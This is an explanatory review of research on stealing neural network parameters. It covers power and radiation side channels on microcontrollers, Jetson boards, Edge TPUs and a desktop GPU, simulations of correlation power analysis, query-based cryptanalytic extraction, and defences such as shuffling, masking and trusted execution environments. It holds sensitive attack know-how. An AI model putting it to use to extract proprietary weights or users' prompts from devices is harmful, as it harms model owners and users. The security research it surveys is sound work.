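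The largest network had three hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons. Batina and colleagues describe how to recover a whole network this way, but the 2018 version of their paper shows results for individual weights and gives no success rate for a complete network. *BlackJack* (2023), a paper about a defence, reports an accuracy loss of less than 1 per cent in networks recovered with CSI NN. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) states that the attack failed to extract parameters from the 32-bit chip, but the 2018 version of Batina and colleagues' paper reports recovering a weight of 2.453 from that chip.

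Graphics processors are harder targets because they do many calculations at once and their clock speed varies. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; final version presented in 2025) describes the first extraction of weights from one using a physical side channel. The team attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers used in products such as cameras and drones. They removed the heat sink and placed a probe beside capacitors near the chip.

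The attacker in this scenario knows the architecture and has a second, identical board. On that board, the researchers compared traces with one weight held constant and traces with the same weight varied, which showed when the weight affected the signal. They also examined NVIDIA's compiled code to find the order in which it adds the products. They needed both results before they could apply CPA to the target.

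The older Jetson Nano used 16-bit weights, with about 35,000 candidates for each. The attack needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to record and another day or two to align in time. Calculating each weight then took six minutes. On the Jetson Orin Nano, which used 8-bit weights, the attack needed 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most.

On the Orin Nano, a single instruction multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the results, so an attacker would have to guess all four weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The researchers avoided this by setting three of the inputs to zero. In the doorbell network, setting the motion input to zero would leave only the brightness weight to guess. But an attacker can choose inputs directly only for the first layer, since later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones. The researchers extracted weights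 only from the first layer on this board.

The researchers attacked a version of EfficientNet, an image classifier with millions of parameters. *BarraCUDA* lists 9,564 extracted parameters from two layers on the Nano and 316 from one layer on the Orin Nano, in each case less than 1 per cent of the model. But the text describes extracting "a kernel", one small group of weights, from the first two layers, so it is unclear whether the researchers calculated all 9,564. At six minutes each, that would take 40 days without parallel processing. The model's weights were random, not trained. The researchers judged that extracting the full model would take more computing power than they had.

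### More information from each trace

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, which newer NVIDIA processors use for most of the arithmetic in large models. Earlier attacks predicted the leakage of one calculation at a time. But a Tensor Core multiplies the same weight by several inputs at once, 16 in this experiment, and the probe measures their combined leakage. The sum of the 16 predictions therefore matches the measurement better than a single prediction does.

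An image classifier also reuses its weights at different positions in a picture, so one trace contains several moments that depend on the same weight. For one weight, combining three such moments ranked the correct candidate first after only 10,000 traces.

The researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. If the second layer takes in all 32 outputs of the first, as is usual, it has another 9,216 weights, so they recovered about 3 per cent of the total. They again set three of every four inputs to zero.

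*Kraken* gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with millions in *BarraCUDA*. The millions apply to 16-bit weights on the older board. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, *BarraCUDA* needed 300,000 on average, so *Kraken* reduced the average at most threefold. However, *Kraken*'s attack succeeded at a higher clock speed and on units with more parallel activity.

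The usual quantisation method sets the scale so that the weight with the largest absolute value gets the largest integer, just as the doorbell's 1.27 became 127. Horvath and colleagues also point out that an attacker who knows this method knows, before recording any traces, that at least one weight in each scaled group is 127 or −127.

### A language model from a metre away

The second part of *Kraken* replaces the probe with an antenna. The target was Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters, running on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. The antenna was 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass, and connected to a radio receiver tuned to the card's clock frequency.

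The researchers recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged those with the same input. They targeted one weight in each of three tables and assumed they already knew the seven weights the card combines with it. This left 5,106 candidates. The correct candidate ranked first for one of the three weights, fifth for another and twelfth for the other.

The attack therefore identified one weight out of about a billion, and only with seven others already known. Without those seven, the researchers estimate up to 44 bits of uncertainty per weight, or about 18 trillion combinations, assuming the attacker can hold the other products constant. Holding them constant is difficult with a language model, because it converts each word fragment into a fixed list of numbers that the attacker can't choose freely. The researchers say the attack has limited practical use. It shows that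 a signal related to the weights reaches beyond the device's case, although a metal shield would block it.

### Recovering one weight exactly

*CSI Neural Network* recovered only approximate weights. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, October 2026) recovered all 32 bits of a decimal weight from a microcontroller's power use.

They used a template attack, which let them measure how the chip leaks instead of assuming it. They first recorded 50,000 traces with known, randomly chosen weights and calculated the typical signal for each Hamming weight. They then put a fixed weight of 1.43 on the chip and looked for the candidate that best explained the new traces.

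The search had three stages. The first tried 40,001 values between −2 and 2, using only the most significant bits of each product, and kept the six best. One was close to 1.43, but the others were close to versions of it that differed by a power of two or in sign, such as 0.715 and 0.3575. These extra candidates arise for much the same reason as the tie between 3 and 6. In the 32-bit format, halving a number changes only its exponent, a separate group of bits that sets its size. The second stage refined the six values, and the third used all 32 bits to choose among 22,550 exact candidates.

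With 171 traces, the attack found the exact weight in 99 per cent of trials, and with 263 or more it succeeded every time. But it recovered only one of the network's 67 weights, the first one the chip uses, and the attacker chose the input to that weight. Conditions also favoured the attack, because the researchers used the same physical board to learn the leakage and to attack it, the chip's program signalled when the calculation began, and the chip did its decimal arithmetic in software, which takes many small steps. Fillo and colleagues leave deeper layers and other devices for future work.

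| Experiment | Device and model | Traces | Position of the sensor | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | Two microcontrollers, small networks | 1,000 to 2,000 | Close to the chip | Individual weights shown, to about 0.01 |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, EfficientNet | Up to 20 million | Beside capacitors on the board | 9,564 listed, under 1 per cent |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, EfficientNet | Up to 3 million | Beside capacitors on the board | 316 listed, under 1 per cent |
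| Kraken, near | Jetson Orin Nano, two-layer network | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | Directly over the chip | All 288 in the first layer |
| Kraken, far | RTX 4090, Llama 3.2 1B | 2 million | 100 cm away, behind glass | 1 of 3 attempted, with 7 others known |
| Guess My Weight | Cortex-M4 microcontroller, 67 weights | 50,000 to prepare, then 263 | Connected to the power supply | 1, exactly |

### Recovering only the architecture

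Most of these attacks assume the attacker already knows the model's architecture. *TPUXtract* recovers the architecture, but not the weights, of models running on Google's Edge TPU accelerator. Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink from a development board and recorded the chip's radiation while it ran a model.

The researchers identified one layer at a time. A layer has 5,530 possible configurations, which specify properties such as its type, size and activation function. They ran these on the same device, recorded a trace of each, and chose the one whose trace best matched the target's. This took about three hours per layer, or three and a half days for a model with 28 layers and a month for one with 242.

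Across 18 public models, the researchers got 99.91 per cent of the settings right. In one of the few errors, they identified a layer of 965 neurons as having 963. The figure does not cover connections in models that add or join the outputs of distant layers, because the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess correctly which layers these were. The attacker must also be able to run other models on the device, which a locked product may prevent.

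An attacker's program running on the same processor as the model can learn its architecture without a probe. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs share. The attacker's program fills part of the cache, waits while the model runs, and then times reads of its own data. Slow reads show that the model has replaced that data. Repeated patterns reveal how often the model runs its multiplication routine, and hence the sizes of its layers. According to *TPUXtract*, a 2020 attack of this kind on a four-core Intel processor recovered the layers but not some of their settings, such as how far a filter moves at each step. DeepCache (2024) uses cache activity to infer the architecture of compiled models.

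Simpler measurements reveal less. In a 2018 attack, the total running time indicated how many layers a model had, but only for models the attacker already knew. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) describes an experiment in which the power use of a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, showed which of several known models it was running. This could help an attacker recognise a public base model, but the method assumes the model is unaltered, so further training would defeat it.

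Timing can reveal weights in special cases. *TPUXtract* reviews a 2020 attack that recovered the weights and biases of simple networks from the time an Intel processor took for decimal arithmetic. Such processors can take much longer when a result is extremely close to zero, so an attacker can learn about a weight by choosing inputs that produce such results. The attack works only if the software leaves these slow calculations in place.

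### Recovering prompts and answers

Physical signals also reveal what a person is doing with a model, which is a different kind of theft from extracting its parameters. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues held a probe near the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, October 2026). With 97.2 per cent accuracy, they identified which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model was generating.

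A second method estimates the 2,048 numbers that the model produces just before it chooses a word fragment. The attacker multiplies these numbers by the model's final table of weights to get a score for every fragment. For words outside the training recordings, the correct fragment ranked in the top 100 of about 128,000 in 67 per cent of cases. The researchers also used the estimated numbers to reconstruct the general meaning of prompts.

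This second attack uses the model's weights rather than recovering them. It works because Llama's weights are public, so keeping weights secret might make it harder. Similarly, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, in *Leaking at the Edge*, recover the inputs of a model on the Edge TPU.

### Shuffling and masking

CPA compares the same calculation across many traces, so one defence is shuffling, where the chip performs independent multiplications in a random order each time. If the doorbell processed brightness and motion in a random order, only half of the traces would capture the brightness multiplication at a given moment. The correlation would fall by about half, and the attacker would need about four times as many traces. In larger layers, each multiplication has many more possible positions.

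*BlackJack* tests shuffling built into the processor. One shuffled network had an accuracy of only 11.7 per cent when it used the weights that an attacker had recovered from it.

Masking randomizes the intermediate values themselves. A chip could split the weight 3 into a random number r and the remainder 3 − r, multiply each part by the input, and add the results. Because r changes on every run, neither part alone has a consistent relation to the weight. This roughly doubles the number of multiplications. ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on whether the complete sum is negative, which can't be determined from either part alone. An attacker can still get around masking by combining the signals from both parts, as *Kraken* combines several moments in a trace, but this normally takes many more traces.

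Batina and colleagues proposed both defences in 2018 without measuring their overhead. They expected masking to slow the model substantially and noted that both methods need a good source of random numbers, which is demanding for a small chip. For models with 16-bit weights, *BarraCUDA* suggests a change with less overhead, which is to start each sum with the neuron's bias instead of zero. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which increases the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to 2³².

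### A defence for chips already in use

The Edge TPU cannot run most of these defences because its hardware performs only a fixed set of operations. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) change the model instead. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights, so that any combination of versions works. Each run then uses one randomly chosen version of each layer.

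The chip can't skip calculations on demand, so for some types of layer it calculates every version in random order and multiplies all but one result by zero. This makes the defence slow:

| Model | Versions per layer | Running time | Stored size | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 | 2.2 to 7.5 ms | 2.3 times as large | +0.6 points |
| Digit classifier | 8 | 2.2 to 11.3 ms | 4.3 times as large | −0.5 points |
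| Small picture classifier | 2 | 2.2 to 5.7 ms | 2.1 times as large | −0.5 points |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 19.5 to 62.0 ms | 1.04 times as large | −0.3 points |

A camera running the protected EfficientNet could process about 16 pictures per second instead of 51. Across all tests, running time rose by a factor of 2.6 to 5.6, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Training the digit classifier with eight versions took 30 times as long.

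The researchers measured leakage with a t-score, which compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs. Engineers usually treat a score above 4.5 as evidence of a leak. With two versions per layer, the score for the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152. Kurian and colleagues attribute the first layer's result to input signals, which the defence does not hide. But attackers can choose the inputs to the first layer, and weight extraction normally starts there.

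With eight versions and stronger pressure to make them different, most of the second layer's signal fell below 4.5, although its peak stayed slightly above. The first layer's peak was 42. Part of the apparent improvement comes from the smaller test, which used 20,000 traces instead of the earlier 100,000. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so the unprotected second layer would have scored about 140 instead of 312 with 20,000 traces.

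The researchers did not try to extract weights from a protected model. An attacker would need only one version of each layer, since every combination of versions works. The attack on the Jetson Nano used up to 20 million traces. The leakage scores show that the defence weakens the signal, but not how many more traces an attacker would need.

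## Simulation and mathematics: how much of a model can be recovered in principle

The laboratory attacks that measured power use and radiation recovered only single weights or early layers, and better equipment might or might not recover the rest. A simulation from November 2026 suggests that better equipment alone would not recover the whole model exactly. Even with noise-free measurements, correlation power analysis (CPA) did not recover every weight of a small image classifier exactly, although its copies worked as well as the original. Other methods, which calculate weights from a model's inputs and outputs alone, have recovered small networks almost perfectly, but under conditions that few products meet.

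### CPA with perfect measurements

Qaiss and colleagues simulated the leakage instead of measuring it. For each weight and each input picture, their program calculated the model's running sum and counted the bits that flipped when the new sum replaced the old one. The simulated attacker knew the architecture and saw exactly these counts. The attack recovered the weights in the order the model uses them. Three of the researchers had also worked on *BarraCUDA*, so these doubts about CPA come partly from people who had made it work on a graphics processor.

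The main target was a trained classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. With 150,000 traces, the attack recovered the first layer perfectly but still produced errors in several deeper layers. By comparison, a simulated attack on the encryption standard AES recovers the whole key from fewer than 10 noise-free traces.

Far fewer traces, about 5,000, were enough to make a functional copy as accurate as the original. Pictures altered to fool this copy worked on the original about as well as pictures made with the exact weights.

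| Model | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 84.45% | About 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size, though Qaiss and colleagues compared only three networks of different designs. Within VGG-11, the attack needed 500 traces to approximately recover the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. They call this growth exponential.

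With 200,000 traces, the attack on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours on a graphics processor, cost more than $5,000, and failed in the next-to-last layer. An attacker can tell where an extraction fails because the best candidate for a weight there scores only slightly higher than the others. They can keep the layers before that point and train the rest, which takes much less data than training a whole model.

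### Rounding makes neighbouring weights look alike

Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so the processor rounds after each calculation. The 16-bit format keeps 11 binary digits, or roughly three decimal ones. Suppose the doorbell camera's processor keeps exactly three decimal digits, and the attacker has to decide whether the first neuron's weight for motion is 1.27 or 1.28:

- With a motion of 0.8, the products are 1.016 and 1.024. Both round to 1.02, so this trace cannot separate the two candidates.
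- With a motion of 0.5, the products are 0.635 and 0.640, which remain different.
- If the running sum is already 35.1, adding 0.635 or 0.640 gives 35.7 either way. A motion of 0.51 would separate the candidates, because the sums then round to 35.7 and 35.8.
- If the running sum is 3,510, adding either product leaves it at 3,510. The weight has no effect at all.

Qaiss and colleagues call such a coincidence a collision. In their classifier, multiplying by the true weight or by its nearest neighbour gave the same rounded product for about 25 per cent of inputs. After the addition, the collision rate was about 50 per cent for the second weight in a sum and approached 100 per cent for the last weights in long sums, because the running total tends to grow. The attacker therefore needs many traces to find the few inputs that distinguish two neighbouring weights, and for some weights no such input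 may exist.

Different sums can flip the same number of bits, in which case CPA cannot distinguish them. Using the number of flipped bits (Hamming distance) still causes fewer such collisions than using the number of bits set to 1 (Hamming weight). An equally accurate copy of the small classifier took 20,000 traces with Hamming weight and 5,000 with Hamming distance.

A weight's sign can also be ambiguous. Floating-point formats store the sign in a separate bit. If all inputs are positive and the products of a positive weight have Hamming weights of 2, 2, 2 and 4, the same weight with a minus sign gives 3, 3, 3 and 5. A constant difference does not affect correlation, so both candidates score equally well. A wrong sign in the small classifier's last layer made it consistently get one class wrong. The researchers could find and reverse this error with a few labelled pictures. In the larger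 models, they detected wrong signs from the poor correlations these caused in the next layer.

### Less variety in deeper layers

CPA compares how the candidates behave on different inputs, but a classifier gradually discards the differences between its inputs. Thousands of pictures of dogs should all produce the answer "dog". ReLU removes some of these differences by turning every negative sum into zero.

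In the doorbell network, the second neuron outputs 0 whenever the brightness is above 0.96, for any motion between 0 and 1. If the attacker records only very bright scenes, the output weight of −0.6 always multiplies zero. Every candidate value for that weight gives the same predicted signal, so recording more bright scenes does not help recover it.

An attacker can partly avoid this problem with image classifiers because they apply the same weight at many positions in a picture. The input may almost always be zero at one position but vary at another. Qaiss and colleagues first used a single fixed position, as *BarraCUDA* had, and failed to copy VGG-11 with 40,000 traces. When they instead chose, for each weight, the position with the most distinct inputs, the copy matched the original's accuracy. Many weights in one of the copy's last layers were still wrong, but some of these had no effect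 because their inputs were always zero.

### How errors spread and disappear

In CPA, one wrongly recovered weight can cause errors in recovering others, and errors in one layer also change the inputs that the attacker calculates for the next. Qaiss and colleagues criticise earlier experiments for ignoring this, since some gave the attack the correct earlier weights.

In the noise-free simulation, however, many small errors disappeared. For example, if the attacker calculates −0.330 instead of −0.334, ReLU turns both into 0. Rounding also removes errors. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80 per cent of the running sums were correct again within a few steps. Convolution and max pooling, which combine several values, made errors more common, while ReLU made them rarer. This helps explain why a copy can work well even if many of its weights are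 slightly wrong. Large errors are less likely to disappear, and noisy measurements produce more of them.

### Random weights and random pictures mislead

Cryptographic keys are random, and attackers usually choose random inputs to find them. Several attacks on neural networks copied this approach, including *BarraCUDA*, which used random weights. Qaiss and colleagues tested the approach with 10,000 traces per model. When they drew weights evenly from −5 to 5, the outputs grew beyond the largest 16-bit number from the fourth layer onwards. With the standard starting values for training, the outputs shrank towards zero. In both cases, values in the deeper layers varied too little, and the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on. It got much further with the trained model.

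The choice of pictures matters for the same reason. Random pixels caused more errors than natural pictures in nearly every layer, especially the deep ones. The researchers suggest that natural pictures produce more varied signals in these layers because the model learned to respond to their shapes and textures. Pictures that the model usually misclassified also worked less well than other natural pictures. Knowing what a model is for therefore helps an attacker choose inputs.

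### Adding realistic noise

Adding noise to the simulation makes the attack much harder. The sums are 16 bits long, so between 0 and 16 bits flip at each step. Random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits raised the number of traces needed for a working copy of the small classifier to about 200,000, and a standard deviation of 8 bits raised it to about 400,000. With a standard deviation of 16 bits, 800,000 traces were not enough.

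Real noise is far stronger. To estimate it, Qaiss and colleagues recreated *BarraCUDA*'s attack in their simulation, using random weights and 12.24 million traces and supplying the correct earlier weights at each step. At a noise level of 850, the simulation recovered 86 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 76 per cent in the second, which is consistent with the physical attack.

They then kept this noise but used a trained model and natural pictures, and made the attack rely on its own recovered weights. The attack correctly recovered only 34 per cent of the first layer's weights and 2 per cent of the second's, so more than 10 million traces were not enough even for the first layer. Because the researchers changed several conditions at once, the result does not show how much each change affected accuracy.

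By a rough calculation, a complete copy of the small classifier would need more than 2 billion traces. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the square of the noise, and a noise level of 850 is about 53 times a level of 16, so the classifier would need about 2,800 times as many traces as it does at 16. The Jetson Nano attack recorded 20 million traces in ten days, and at that rate recording them all would take about three years.

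### Finding weights from bends in the output

Another approach needs no probe. As an input to a ReLU network changes, the output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, where the line bends. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these bends to calculate a model's weights.

In the doorbell network, the attacker holds the motion at 0 and slowly raises the brightness. The first neuron switches on at a brightness of 0.4, where 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0. The attacker finds this point by looking for a change in the slope of the score, then measures how the score responds to tiny changes in each input on both sides of it.

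| Input that the attacker raises slightly | Slope just below 0.4 | Slope just above 0.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.4404 | 0.8904 | 0.45 |
| Motion | −0.18 | 0.963 | 1.143 |

The second neuron contributes equally on both sides of the bend, so subtracting removes its contribution. The differences are the first neuron's weights multiplied by its output weight, 0.9 × 0.5 and 0.9 × 1.27. Dividing the second difference by the first gives 2.54, the ratio of the two weights. If the attacker sets the weight for brightness to 1, the weight for motion is 2.54, and the bias must be −0.4 for the sum to be zero at the bend.

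These are twice the original values, as in the equivalent network described earlier. The method can therefore produce a perfect functional copy of the model, but it cannot recover the exact parameters.

The attacker cannot tell from the bend on which side the neuron is active, because a neuron with weights of −1 and −2.54 and a bias of 0.4 would bend the output at the same points. The attacker has to determine the sign of each neuron with further queries. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and repeat the process for the next layer.

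Carlini and colleagues extracted a network of about 100,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. They needed about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

### Precision, depth and layer types

This result depends on strong assumptions. The attacker knew the architecture, could send any numbers as inputs, and received the complete output, calculated with 64-bit precision. All the neurons used ReLU.

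The attacker has to measure tiny changes in the output precisely. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, found that rounding the output to the nearest 2⁻³¹, or about half a billionth, completely stopped the original attack. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues initially recovered weights to within about 10⁻⁶, but the error grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which could make the third impossible to recover, so they needed an extra step to refine each layer before moving to the next.

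The 2020 method tried every combination of signs in a layer, and a layer with 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a much faster method and applied it to a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but assumed that the attacker already had the weights without their signs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods could rarely obtain those weights beyond the third layer.

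One reason is that about half of the neurons in a layer are off for any given input, so each bend reveals only some of the weights. The attacker has to combine partial results, and can mistakenly combine results from different layers. Liu and colleagues corrected for this and extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, using only inputs and outputs, though each hidden layer had just eight neurons. Their larger network had about 25,000 parameters, 98 per cent of them in the first layer. The copy of that network was accurate to within 0.036 per cent on 73 per cent of the possible inputs.

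Many image classifiers use max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. If these are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, the layer passes on 0.7, and an attacker can't see the neuron at 0 switch on. In *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead look for inputs where two neighbours tie for largest. The slope of the model's output changes abruptly at a tie, as it does when a visible neuron switches on. Because both neighbours use the same weights at different positions, this change provides an equation for those weights.

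Chen and colleagues used about 210 million queries to extract all the parameters of a reduced version of LeNet-5, an early classifier for handwritten digits. That many queries would take 81 days at 30 pictures per second, the limit for the commercial camera boards described earlier. An attacker may no longer need to know the architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) calculate the weights and work out the architecture from which ones are zero. This is possible because a small filter uses only a small part of the picture, so the weights for the rest are zero. They correctly recovered the architecture of every model they tested.

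Progress on extracting language models is more limited. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers one type of block inside a transformer, the usual design for language models. The method compares the block's outputs for an input and its negative, but the block has to be isolated from the rest of the model.

### When the attacker sees only the answer

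A product may reveal only a label, such as "person", without a score, so an attacker cannot observe the slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack for this case, which searches for inputs where the label changes. The attack took several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters.

Carlini and others developed a method in 2025 that they expected to scale better to large networks, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes this. Some neurons almost never switch on or off, and the number of queries needed to find the inputs at which they switch grows exponentially with the network's depth.

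ReLU hides information in deep layers, just as it hides information from CPA. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, compared it with Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. They gave the attacker unrealistic help, including access to values inside the network. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU.

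### A probe that shows which neurons are active

*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) combines the mathematical method with a physical side channel. The attack uses the probe only to learn whether a neuron is on or off, and calculates the weights from that.

To find the bend in the doorbell's first neuron, the attacker sets the motion to 0 and tries a brightness of 0, which leaves the neuron off, and then 1, which turns it on. The attacker next tries the midpoint, 0.5, where it is on, then 0.25, where it is off, and keeps halving the interval until it closes in on 0.4. With the brightness at 0, the same search over motion gives 0.1575. The neuron's sum is zero at both points, so:

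0.4w₁ + b = 0 and 0.1575w₂ + b = 0

Setting w₁ to 1 gives b = −0.4 and w₂ = 2.54, as before. The probe detects the neuron's state before the pooling layer, so the attacker never needs the model's score and pooling can't hide the bend.

The experiment ran STMicroelectronics' software on one of the company's microcontrollers. This software always takes the same time to calculate ReLU, which prevents timing attacks. It turns the number's sign into 32 bits, all 0 or all 1, and uses them to keep the number or replace it with zero. The two cases therefore differ in many bits, which makes them much easier to distinguish than two neighbouring weights. A standard clustering program sorted the traces into two groups, so the researchers did not need a second device with known weights.

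| Model | Parameters | Queries | Agreement with the original's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, five layers | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Fully connected network, four layers | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

A MobileNet copy that the researchers trained on the same queries and labels agreed with the original only 21.1 per cent of the time. Most of the extracted MobileNet's remaining disagreement with the original came from the last layer, which has no ReLU and therefore no bends, so the researchers had to train that layer on the original's labels. With the true last layer, the extracted MobileNet agreed with the original 99.56 per cent of the time.

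The figures in the table are for a probe that always identifies a neuron's state correctly from one trace. In the physical test on 12 neurons, the probe was right 85.9 per cent of the time. Finding one bend takes about 40 such decisions, and the chance of getting all of them right is 0.859⁴⁰, or 0.2 per cent. Taking a majority vote over 13 traces raises the accuracy of each decision to 99.9 per cent and the share of correct bends to 96 per cent, but it also raises the number of traces needed to about 5 million for the MobileNet and about 870 million for the largest network. The attacker would still need a way to discard the wrong bends, a problem Coqueret and colleagues leave for future work.

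Errors also accumulated from layer to layer. In the MobileNet, the largest weight error grew from 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer. The researchers tested only floating-point models, and only on a chip that processes neurons one after another. On a graphics processor, the signals from many neurons would overlap.

### What a simulation can settle

If CPA fails with perfect measurements, a more sensitive probe will not make it succeed. Qaiss and colleagues also made the task easier by assuming a known architecture and leaving out the four parameters per channel in the layers that rescale intermediate values. Their failure to recover every weight is therefore strong evidence against this form of CPA on 16-bit models.

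Other attacks may exceed this limit. In the same study, switching from Hamming weight to Hamming distance cut the number of traces needed by three quarters, and choosing better positions in the picture made VGG-11 extractable. The simulation also left out two techniques described earlier: *Kraken*'s combination of several moments in a trace and the template attack in *Guess My Weight*.

A better leakage model could resolve some collisions but not others. If two different sums flip the same number of bits, an attacker who can tell which bits flipped can tell the sums apart. If two weights give identical sums for every input, measuring those sums cannot tell the weights apart, but the attacker loses little because a copy with the wrong weight gives the same answers for those inputs.

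Success in a simulation is weaker evidence than failure, because a simulation can leave out the noise and errors of real measurements. The figure of 5,000 traces for the small classifier assumes no noise, and the agreement figures from Coqueret and colleagues assume an error-free probe. Neither study extracted a complete model from physical measurements.

Both studies also leave out quantised models, which are common on phones and small devices. Qaiss and colleagues think integer arithmetic may make CPA easier. An 8-bit weight has at most 256 possible values, and adding integers involves no rounding as long as the sum fits. With an input of 4, for example, weights of 50 and 51 add 200 and 204 to the running total, and the two results stay different however large that total is. The loss of variety in deep layers would remain. Quantisation could make extraction harder for the mathematical methods,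 because rounding hides the small output changes they measure. Coqueret and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this.

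## Tests of the protections proposed for on-device models

Encrypting a model's file does not protect its parameters while the model is running. Most proposed protections keep the decrypted parameters in a part of the processor that even the device's owner cannot inspect. That part is usually too small and slow for a whole model, so many designs disguise the parameters and let a faster chip outside it do most of the arithmetic. Researchers have broken several of these disguises, one of them within 12 seconds. Protecting the faster chip too removes the need for a disguise, but the design that does this on existing mobile chips does not protect the parameters from someone who opens the device.

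### Why a whole model rarely fits in a TEE

On phones with Arm processors, the usual trusted execution environment (TEE) is TrustZone, which gives the processor two modes, the Normal World and the Secure World. Android and its apps run in the Normal World. The Secure World has its own small operating system for jobs such as managing keys. The hardware assigns each part of memory to one world, and software in the Normal World cannot read the Secure World's memory, even with root access.

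Tools that copy decrypted models from an app's memory therefore could not reach a model in the Secure World. But the Secure World typically has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). An 8-bit version of MobileNetV2 fits, while a language model with 3 billion 4-bit parameters needs 47 times the upper figure.

The Secure World also rarely has an accelerator. Phone makers leave the GPU or NPU in the Normal World so that every app can use it, and the accelerator's driver does not run on the Secure World's specialised operating system. A model in the Secure World therefore has to run on the CPU. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) cites slowdowns of up to 50 times for language models that run entirely in a TEE, and *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports a slowdown of 112 times.

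*TZ-LLM* is designed to get around both limits. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), it splits the NPU driver between the two worlds and decrypts the model's layers as the computation reaches them.

### Sending disguised weights to the accelerator

Most designs split the model between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the unprotected part of the device. DarkneTZ (2020) runs the last layers inside the TEE and leaves the first ones outside, where, as Moon and colleagues point out, they have no protection. The last layers most easily reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, so DarkneTZ protects that data better than it protects the model.

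ShadowNet (2023) keeps small steps, such as activation functions, in the TEE and sends the multiplications by the weights to the accelerator after disguising the weights. In a transformer, these multiplications make up about two thirds of the arithmetic, and the small steps make up less than 8 per cent.

The doorbell network shows how the computation is split between the TEE and the accelerator. Its first neuron has weights (0.5, 1.27) and its second has (−0.734, 0.3). Suppose the TEE multiplies the first pair by 0.4 and the second by 3, swaps their order, and gives the accelerator (−2.202, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.508). For brightness 0.4 and motion 0.8, the accelerator returns −0.1608 and 0.4864. The TEE divides these by 3 and 0.4 and swaps them back, which gives 1.216 and −0.0536. After it adds the biases and applies ReLU, the neurons output 1.016 and 0.346, as before. In practice, the TEE also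 hides the inputs by adding random numbers and later subtracts their effect.

This arrangement saves the TEE a lot of computation when the layers are large. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, the TEE does 768 divisions per input to undo the scaling, instead of 589,824 multiplications.

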